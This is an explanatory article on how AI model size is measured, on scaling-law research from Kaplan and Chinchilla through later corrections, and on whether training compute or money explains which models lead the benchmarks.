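# Are bigger AI models more likely to be the state of the art, and who can afford to build them?

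## What counts as a bigger model, and what counts as the state of the art

A large language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which their developers have made much larger over the years because they expected larger models to give better answers. Since about 2018, the models with the best scores on standard tests have often been among the largest at the time, and nearly all of the largest have come from companies rather than universities. It is less clear whether size is the reason, because a company that can pay for a very large model can also pay for good data and good engineers, and because "large" has more than one meaning.

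### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" normally means how many there are. During training, the developer sets them by feeding the model text, comparing its predictions with what follows, and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The text is split into tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one.

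Training compute is the total arithmetic that this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, derives the usual rule of thumb. To make a prediction, a model does about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so:

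training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a model trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The rule is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation a model does to relate the tokens of a long text to one another. When a developer doesn't disclose the number of parameters or tokens, Epoch AI estimates the computation from the hardware instead. It multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed that large training runs achieve, typically 30 to 50%.

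### Dense models and mixtures of experts

The formula as it stands assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token. A model built that way is dense. Many recent large models have another design, the mixture of experts, which Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, explain from the builder's side. In each layer of a dense model, one block of parameters handles every token. A mixture of experts has a pool of such blocks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up those experts' outputs, weighted by the router. With N experts in the pool and K of them at work on any one token, the two counts of parameters are:

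total parameters = shared parameters + N × parameters per expert

active parameters = shared parameters + K × parameters per expert

The shared parameters are those that every token uses. If a layer has 128 experts and the router picks four, a token uses about 3% of the experts but a larger share of the whole model, because it also uses the shared parameters.

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters, rather than the total. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), a widely adopted heuristic estimates training FLOP per token as six times the active parameter count. The training FLOP formula in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) already left out the number of experts.

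Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, shows how much this matters. According to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), it has about 1 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Putting the trillion into the formula would give 9.3 × 10²⁵, 31 times too much. Even the correct figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Moonshot then trained K2 further on tool use and other tasks. Data sources describe this later stage differently. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while Epoch AI, which supplies the data, says it records fine-tuning in a separate column.

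Idle parameters can still improve a model. In small-scale experiments, Moonshot's researchers held the number of active parameters fixed and added experts, and the model's error fell each time. A model with 48 experts for every active one needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given error than a model with eight for every active one. But a developer has to store all the extra parameters, update them and keep them synchronized across many chips. Tao and colleagues found that training slowed on their older software as they added experts, although the useful work per token hardly changed. Total size therefore affects both quality and cost in ways that the compute formula leaves out.

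"Bigger" can mean more total parameters, more active parameters or more training compute, and a model can be bigger by one measure but smaller by another. K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3, the model whose design it follows, but 13% fewer active ones. Training compute also depends on how much text the model is trained on, so it may not match either parameter count. A dense model with 27 billion parameters would use as much training compute as K2 if it were trained on about 18 trillion tokens, though it would have one thirty-seventh of K2's total parameters.

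How impressive a small model's result looks can depend on whether size is measured by total or active parameters. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on a well-known index. Willison (2026) gave GLM-5.2's size as 753 billion parameters, 28 times as many as the Qwen model. But GLM-5.2 is a mixture of experts with 40 billion active parameters, by the count in Tao and colleagues' survey. If the Qwen model is dense, as its name suggests (Alibaba usually puts the active count in the names of its mixtures), GLM-5.2 has only about one and a half times as many active parameters. The smaller model's result is still impressive by that measure. The survey puts GLM-5.2's total at 744 billion, and Tao and colleagues warn that conventions for counting parameters are not fully standardised.

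The table below lists the sizes of four models and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks on one scale.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 133.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 140.6 |
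| Qwen3-235B-A22B, "thinking" version | 25 July 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 144.8 |

In the table, the models with fewer active parameters do better, but they were also released later, and developers' methods improved throughout the year. Four hand-picked models are not enough to separate the effect of size from the effect of release date. The same problem affects much larger samples, in less obvious forms.

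### The best score, on what and when

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which models are scored. The state of the art is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. Each benchmark therefore has its own state of the art, and which model leads can depend on details unrelated to size.

One of those details is the choice of tasks. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average over a set of benchmarks. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points, but they did well on different tasks. Astra led by 59.1% to 52.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, while Fable led on a test of long office projects and another of scientific programming. Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of the index, so Astra's seven-point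 lead gave it an advantage of 0.7 of a point overall, and slightly different weights would have broken the tie. The order can also change on benchmarks outside the index. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, passing 10.8% of attempts, with Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Astra at 4.8%.

Averages also change when their makers revise them. Artificial Analysis first reported, in a post that OODA Loop reproduced, that Astra performed about as well on the index as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September, put Astra four points ahead of Sol and second to Fable 5.1. Within days, version 4.3 put it six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable. Between these results, the company had replaced several tests, changed weights and fixed parts of its grading. Fable 5.1's own score was 66 on 1 September and 53 on version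 4.3, so scores from different versions can't be compared directly. A score is of little use without a version and a date, which is why Raschka, who uses the index in his gallery of models, records when he collected each set of scores.

Some of these revisions are unavoidable. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the leading models were close to the maximum score. Once that happens, a very large model and a merely good one score about the same, so size will appear to have stopped mattering in a study that relies on that benchmark.

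Which model is the state of the art also depends on the date. On Artificial Analysis's index, the top model was Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in early August and Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September. In June the top model was not available to use, and the best one customers could get scored four points lower. All of these models came from Anthropic, so the leading organisation stayed the same while the leading model changed twice in under three months. This is a reason to treat the leading model and the leading organisation separately.

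Leads are also often too small to measure. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Three other models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) scored above 161, so which of the four counts as the state of the art depends partly on sampling luck.

Finally, a score depends on test-time compute, the computing that a model does while it answers. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token (*Inference economics of language models*, 2025), so a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses far more compute than a model of the same size that replies at once. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B came out in July 2025 in two versions with the same number of parameters. The "instruct" version scores 139.0 on Epoch AI's index and the "thinking" version 144.8, and the intervals around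 the two scores do not overlap. The versions differ in training as well as in how long they reason.

Users of some models can now set how much computation the model uses on a task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports results for Astra at several levels of effort, from $0.82 per task at the lowest to $3.26 at the highest. Astra ties with Fable only at the highest level, where it writes about 27,000 tokens per task and Fable writes 78,000. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* limits models that do not reason at length to 16,384 tokens, but lets reasoning models write as much as their makers allow. These rules are sensible for testing what each product can do, but they make the results a poor measure of what its parameters contribute.

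The word "frontier" is also ambiguous. It usually means a model at or near the best general performance of its time, but Epoch AI's database defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. Frontier models in this sense use the most compute by definition, so they can't be used to test whether the best models use the most compute. The database's wider category of "notable" models has a milder version of this problem, since a model can qualify by advancing the state of the art or by having cost more than a million dollars to develop. Selecting some models for their results and others for their cost makes it harder to use the sample to study how the two are related.

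### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that bigger models win may mean that more parameters give better results, that more training compute does, or that richer organisations do better. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the three best open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, all had a trillion or more parameters in total. This seems to support the claim about parameters, although one of the three, Kimi K2.6, has only 32 billion active parameters. The observation doesn't show how much compute went into any of the models, or whether they led because of their size or because the companies able to build at that size were good at everything else.

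Epoch AI's *AI scaling* makes the claim about compute when it says that training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance". That could be true even if the claim about parameters is false, because a developer with a fixed amount of compute can spend it on a larger model or on training a smaller one on more text. Extra parameters make the result worse once the model is larger than the compute-optimal size, which is the size that gives the best result for that compute. Adding parameters can also help when compute is held constant, as in Moonshot's experiments, where adding experts raised the total number of parameters and lowered the error.

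Money is an even less direct measure of model size than training compute is. It buys training compute, and the cost of a run helps keep others out, but it also pays for staff, data, failed experiments and test-time compute. A rich organisation could lead for years without ever training the largest model, so showing that leaders are rich does not show that their models are large. A close link between compute and scores also does not show who will be able to afford the compute. Even if compute matters a great deal, money could matter little if chips became cheap enough or better methods let poorer groups reach the same result with less.

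Each kind of evidence has different limitations. Training experiments, in which researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, are the best guide to cause and effect. But they usually measure the error in predicting text rather than success on a benchmark, and they are small. The runs behind Moonshot's finding about experts used thousands of times less compute than K2. Comparisons of released models use real products and real scores, but they mix the effects of size with those of date, data and developer. They can also be circular. For some secretive developers, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's benchmark scores, and it warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores. The record of past leaders bears most directly on the question, but it holds few cases, and the sizes of closed models, which companies offer only as a service, are often guesses.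 Epoch AI's least certain entries may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Studies of how fast smaller models catch up can show how long an advantage lasts, though a small model may catch up partly by training on a large one's outputs, in which case it still needed someone to build the large one. Figures on cost and on who builds what show who is able to compete, but not whether spending more is the reason a developer wins.

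## Training experiments that vary model size

Researchers who train many models that differ only in size usually compare them by loss rather than benchmark scores, because very small models do little better than chance on many benchmarks. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 1.94 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens, because e^1.94 is about 7. The exponential of the loss is called the perplexity.

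### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of network on which nearly all language models now run. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also varied the shape of the networks, which hardly mattered: a network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Size mattered a good deal, and in a very regular way. When there was plenty of data, the loss followed a power law:

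L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This 5% cut is the same whether a developer goes from one million parameters to two million or from half a billion to a billion. Training compute followed a similar law with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowered the loss by about 11%. These gains are modest for the money spent, but they held over more than six orders of magnitude, which let a company roughly predict what a larger model would achieve before paying for it.

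Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger, train it on less than twice as much text, and stop well before the loss levels off. The large models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

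### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too big for the compute behind them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of runs they fixed the compute at nine levels between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the size of the model within each level. Every level produced a valley. The smallest models had too few parameters, the largest used up the compute before they had processed enough text, and the loss was lowest somewhere in between. They then fitted a formula to the final losses of all their runs:

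L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The first term shrinks only as N grows, and the second only as D grows. Once A/N^α is small, adding parameters therefore reduces the loss very little, and almost all further improvement has to come from more data.

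Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how best to split compute between model size and training data. They got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much text. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter.

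Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to how developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model's parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, whatever the length of training. Their figures for short training therefore came from partway through long runs, when the adjustments were still large. A run planned to be short would have ended with a lower loss. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best model size departs from a straight power law as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two recommendations at 10²¹ FLOP by training a model with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the older advice, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

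### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues also ran the test at full scale. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, and more than four times as much data. The table lists the formula's predictions beside the models' scores. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, BIG-bench is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, and RACE-h is a reading test.

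| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss, with E = 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h | 71.6% | 82.3% |

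Gopher's limited size adds little to its predicted loss, while its limited data adds five times as much. With these constants, even a model with infinitely many parameters would have a predicted loss of 1.94 if trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, no better than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla used slightly more training compute than Gopher, but cutting its data to 1.2 trillion tokens to equalise the two would raise its predicted loss by less than 0.01.

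Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on three of the four common-sense tests for which both had scores, although that model had over seven times as many parameters and used about one and a half times as much compute. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that more parameters in themselves give better results. They are less at odds with the claim that more training compute does, since Chinchilla beat Gopher with about the same amount of compute, allocated differently.

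However, this comparison covers only two models, and they differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla's developers used a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters at higher precision. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the newer set-up clearly performed better than the older one, so part of the 7.6-point difference on MMLU comes from the better method. A larger training set is also more likely to contain text from the tests, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the language-modelling results than on MMLU and BIG-bench.

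### Correcting the published fit

The formula's constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They had noticed that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, gave 20. The published range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was also implausibly narrow, since that precision would have required some 600,000 training runs. One cause was rounding, because writing 0.28 for 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other, confirmed by one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors, was that the fitting program stopped too early. The corrected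 fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later re-read the same chart and again put the exponent near 0.50, with an uncertainty more than forty times wider than the published one.

With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. Chinchilla's is still lower, but by less than half the original margin. The point about an infinitely large Gopher no longer holds, because its loss would be 1.95, which is lower than Chinchilla's. So the advice to balance size and data is sound, but the more dramatic conclusions one can draw from the 2022 constants depend on a fitting error.

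Even a formula that fits its data well may be inaccurate for much larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. A company that plans a very large run from small ones relies on one of these curves, and the small runs alone give it little reason to choose that curve over the others.

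### Why developers train small models for longer

Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that serves millions of users also has to pay for inference. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore fixed the loss and minimised the lifetime total:

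total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × inference tokens

Both terms contain N, but only the first contains the training tokens. The more a company expects people to use the model, the more it gains from overtraining, which means choosing a smaller N and training on more text to reach the same loss. In Sardana and colleagues' example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to process 2 trillion tokens of requests and answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer saves 17% of total compute. That figure uses the uncorrected Chinchilla constants. With the corrected ones, the smaller model needs about 580 billion training tokens and takes a fifth more compute to train than the larger one, but the total saving rises to about 28%.

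The argument depends on small models continuing to improve as they are trained on more data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of up to 6 billion parameters and found no point at which improvement stopped. Their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and larger ones were still improving at up to 1,000. However, the gains came more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict.

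Overtraining makes it harder to judge the value of size from the models on sale. A small model may be strong because its developer spent extra training compute to make up for its size, so its strength doesn't show that size has stopped mattering. Developers' reasons for overtraining may also help explain why leading models seem to have shrunk in 2023 and 2024. In mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training tokens to parameters is ambiguous because it can be calculated with either active or total parameters. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 480 tokens per active parameter, which is heavy overtraining by the Chinchilla rule, but on only 15 per total parameter, which is slightly too few. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the rule from dense models, where the two parameter counts are the same.

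### When the data runs out

All of this assumes developers can always find more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by about 3%. They simulated the shortage by training on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute.

In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss, even with D fixed. But in these experiments, with standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models went through the same text many times, and the larger ones began to memorise quirks of that text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, fixed the problem. The largest models needed about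 thirty times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a limit that Kim and colleagues estimate at 3.43.

They then used the compute to train several models of 300 million parameters each, instead of one large model, and averaged their predictions. Three of these models together, with 900 million parameters in total, performed better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the estimated limit of increasing both the size and the number of models.

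More compute still improved results in these experiments when text was scarce, though training a single bigger model was not the best way to use it. It is less certain that this holds for leading models. K2's training set was more than 75,000 times larger than 200 million tokens, and although Kim and colleagues believe the gains persist with more data, that is an extrapolation.

### Trading size for time to answer

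A smaller model is cheaper to run, so for the price of one answer from a large model it can make several attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model is 14 times smaller than a rival and gets 14 attempts at a problem while the rival gets one. If the smaller model succeeds on 5% of attempts, its chance of at least one right answer is 51%, which beats a rival that succeeds 40% of the time. If it succeeds on only 0.1% of attempts, its chance is 1.4%.

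Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how developers should train a model if they know that people will have it make repeated attempts at each task. They fitted scaling laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, on eight simple tasks, and added the number of attempts as a third variable beside size and data. Every model got the same inference compute per token, 140 billion FLOP, which is enough for one pass through a model of Chinchilla's size, ten through a model with 7 billion parameters or a hundred through one with 700 million. The best choice was a far smaller model, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained heavily overtrained models, which beat the compute-optimal ones at equal inference compute.

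On mathematics, small models can make up for much larger differences in size by searching among many candidate solutions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) used two sets of competition problems to compare small models that search this way with far larger ones that reason through each problem once. The small models did better with 100 to 1,000 times less total compute across pre-training and inference.

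As the arithmetic above shows, extra attempts help little on problems that the small model almost never solves, and those problems often determine which model is the state of the art. In the formula, a problem also counts as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which attempt that is. A program can check a formal proof or code that comes with tests, but it can't check a legal memo this way, so fifty drafts may help the reader no more than one.

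Heavy use also wears the advantage away. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a model that was allowed extra test-time compute with one about 14 times larger, at equal total compute. If the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can spend this many times its normal inference compute before the totals match:

M + 3 × (M − 1) × pre-training tokens / inference tokens

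With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 400 times its normal test-time compute if it will process only a tenth as many tokens in use as in pre-training. If it will process ten times as many, the limit falls to 18 times. In the experiment, extra test-time compute generally gave better results than a larger model when expected use was light compared with pre-training, though the result also depended on how hard the questions were. A small model with a lot of searching might therefore suit a research group with a few very valuable problems better than a company with a billion users.

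### Does a lower loss mean a better model?

Within a single family, models with lower loss tend to score higher on benchmarks. Sardana and colleagues ran their 47 models on a broad collection of tests and found that the average score was closely correlated with loss.

An exchange between two leading companies in late 2026 showed that the link is weaker for finished products. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's record. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its private code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated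 that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Pre-training evidently still produces gains, although a plot of loss against date does not separate the effect of larger models from that of more data or better methods.

The reply came from Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is a good forecast of a model's strength when pre-training ends. But it does not register what happens in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures he gave for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

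| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher, as expected from the scaling laws. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it presumably comes from test-time compute, since o3 also reasons at length before it answers, and the figures do not separate the two. There is a similar but smaller effect among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Losses from different companies are not comparable, because each company measures on its own code.

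Open-weight models allow a fairer comparison because anyone can test them on the same text. In late November 2026, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters in this way. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores (95% interval 35 to 75%). This is a statistical comparison of released models, not an experiment, and Ivanov doubts that the result applies to closed models. If it is roughly right, a large share of recent progress has come from work that the scaling laws do not describe.

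### One recipe at a time

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes when a developer changes its size and keeps everything else the same. A different training recipe can change the law's constants, and occasionally it reverses the effect of size. For example, Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model performed worse than a smaller one under the standard settings but better under their own.

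Diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing them one by one, are another example. Researchers often cite a finding that these models need about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary ones to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Measured in the old way, the gap was 17.8 times. A more exact way of scoring the same models reduced it to 12.8, and design changes reduced it further, to 7.8 and, in the most favourable version, 3.0. The gap attributed to diffusion models as a class was largely due to one training recipe and one way of measuring.

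Rival laboratories differ in their data, designs and reinforcement learning, and they publish little about any of it. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, a change of recipe that lowers the loss by 3.4% reduces it as much as doubling the compute would, so a laboratory with better methods could lead with a much cheaper model. Outsiders can't train OpenAI's and Anthropic's recipes side by side at several sizes to find out how often that happens, so the main evidence is the models the laboratories have released.

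## Statistical comparisons of released models

Released models that used more training compute tend to score higher. The largest study of this pattern is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and found that compute explains about 32% of the differences between their scores. Using the same equation, they put compute's share of the best models' performance at 80 to 90%, which is a different measure from its share of the differences between models. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in front without superior access to compute.

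### An equation for 809 models

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with a correction for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues turned each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the climb from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than the climb from 50% to 90%. On a percentage scale, any model near the top would seem to have almost stopped improving. They then fitted this equation:

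log-odds of the score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect is shared by all models released in the same period, of which there are three, each nine to twelve months long. It represents improvements in method that spread through the whole field. The developer effect is shared by all of one company's models and represents any lasting advantage the company has, such as better data or engineers. The model effect is whatever remains.

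With period and developer held fixed, ten times the compute multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.2 (an increase of 0.789 in the log-odds). A model that scored 30% would then score 49%, and one that scored 85% would score 93%.

The same coefficient converts the other effects into amounts of compute. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Models from the last period score 0.692 higher than comparable models from the first, so the equivalent multiple is

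M = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

In other words, the methods that spread between the first period and the last did as much for scores as 7.5 times the compute.

By this conversion, Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models trained with about 60 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's matched those trained with 2.3 times as much. For OpenAI the estimated factor is about ten, but the effect of 0.805 has a standard error of 0.692, so a rough 95% range runs from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as imprecise. The study provides good evidence that some companies get more out of their compute than others, but hardly any on whether the leading companies do.

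### What the 32% and the 88% measure

The 32% is a share of the spread among all 809 models. Compute, date and developer are correlated, since large companies train large models and later models tend to be larger. To separate their contributions, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. The three factors together explain 53% of the spread, and the remaining 47% comes from differences between individual models. Even among models from the same major developer, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times as much compute.

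Part of that unexplained spread probably reflects how Mertens and colleagues built the sample. Most of the data come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. It includes 770 models that derive from only 211 base models, because users download a model, train it a little further and upload the result. The study counts only the base model's training text for each variant, so compute can't explain why one variant of the same base model beats another. When they kept only the 122 models from ten major developers, the share of the spread that compute explains rose to 45%.

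The 80 to 90% is compute's share of a single model's score, calculated by adding up the parts of the model's log-odds in the equation. For the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, the share was 77%. For the best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it was 88%. These figures are consistent with the 32%, which concerns differences between models. If every developer had used the same enormous amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, although all of them would do badly without it.

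But a share of this kind depends on where one starts counting, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published shares match the coefficients only if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a starting point the paper does not state. Starting at 10²¹ FLOP, still thousands of times less than Kimi K2 used, would give 62% and 84%.

The change between the two models avoids this problem. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. According to the equation, compute contributed 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. Compute alone would account for more than the whole rise. But the model effect is large, equivalent to GPT-4.5 losing more than 97% of its compute, because GPT-4.5 did much worse for its compute relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B did relative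 to Meta's.

### Weaker returns at the top

One explanation for that shortfall is that compute buys less at the top of the range than the equation assumes. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models, divided by training compute:

| Sample | Models | Effect of ten times the compute on log-odds | A score of 50% becomes |
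|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 61% |

The effect of compute is positive and statistically significant in all four samples, so the basic finding that compute helps is sound. However, the size of the effect strongly influences the conclusion about leaders. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With the larger models' slope, this increase accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 rise in log-odds, or about two thirds of it rather than more than all of it. Better methods therefore matter more among the larger models, where the period effect of 0.80 is equivalent to using about 50 times the compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample.

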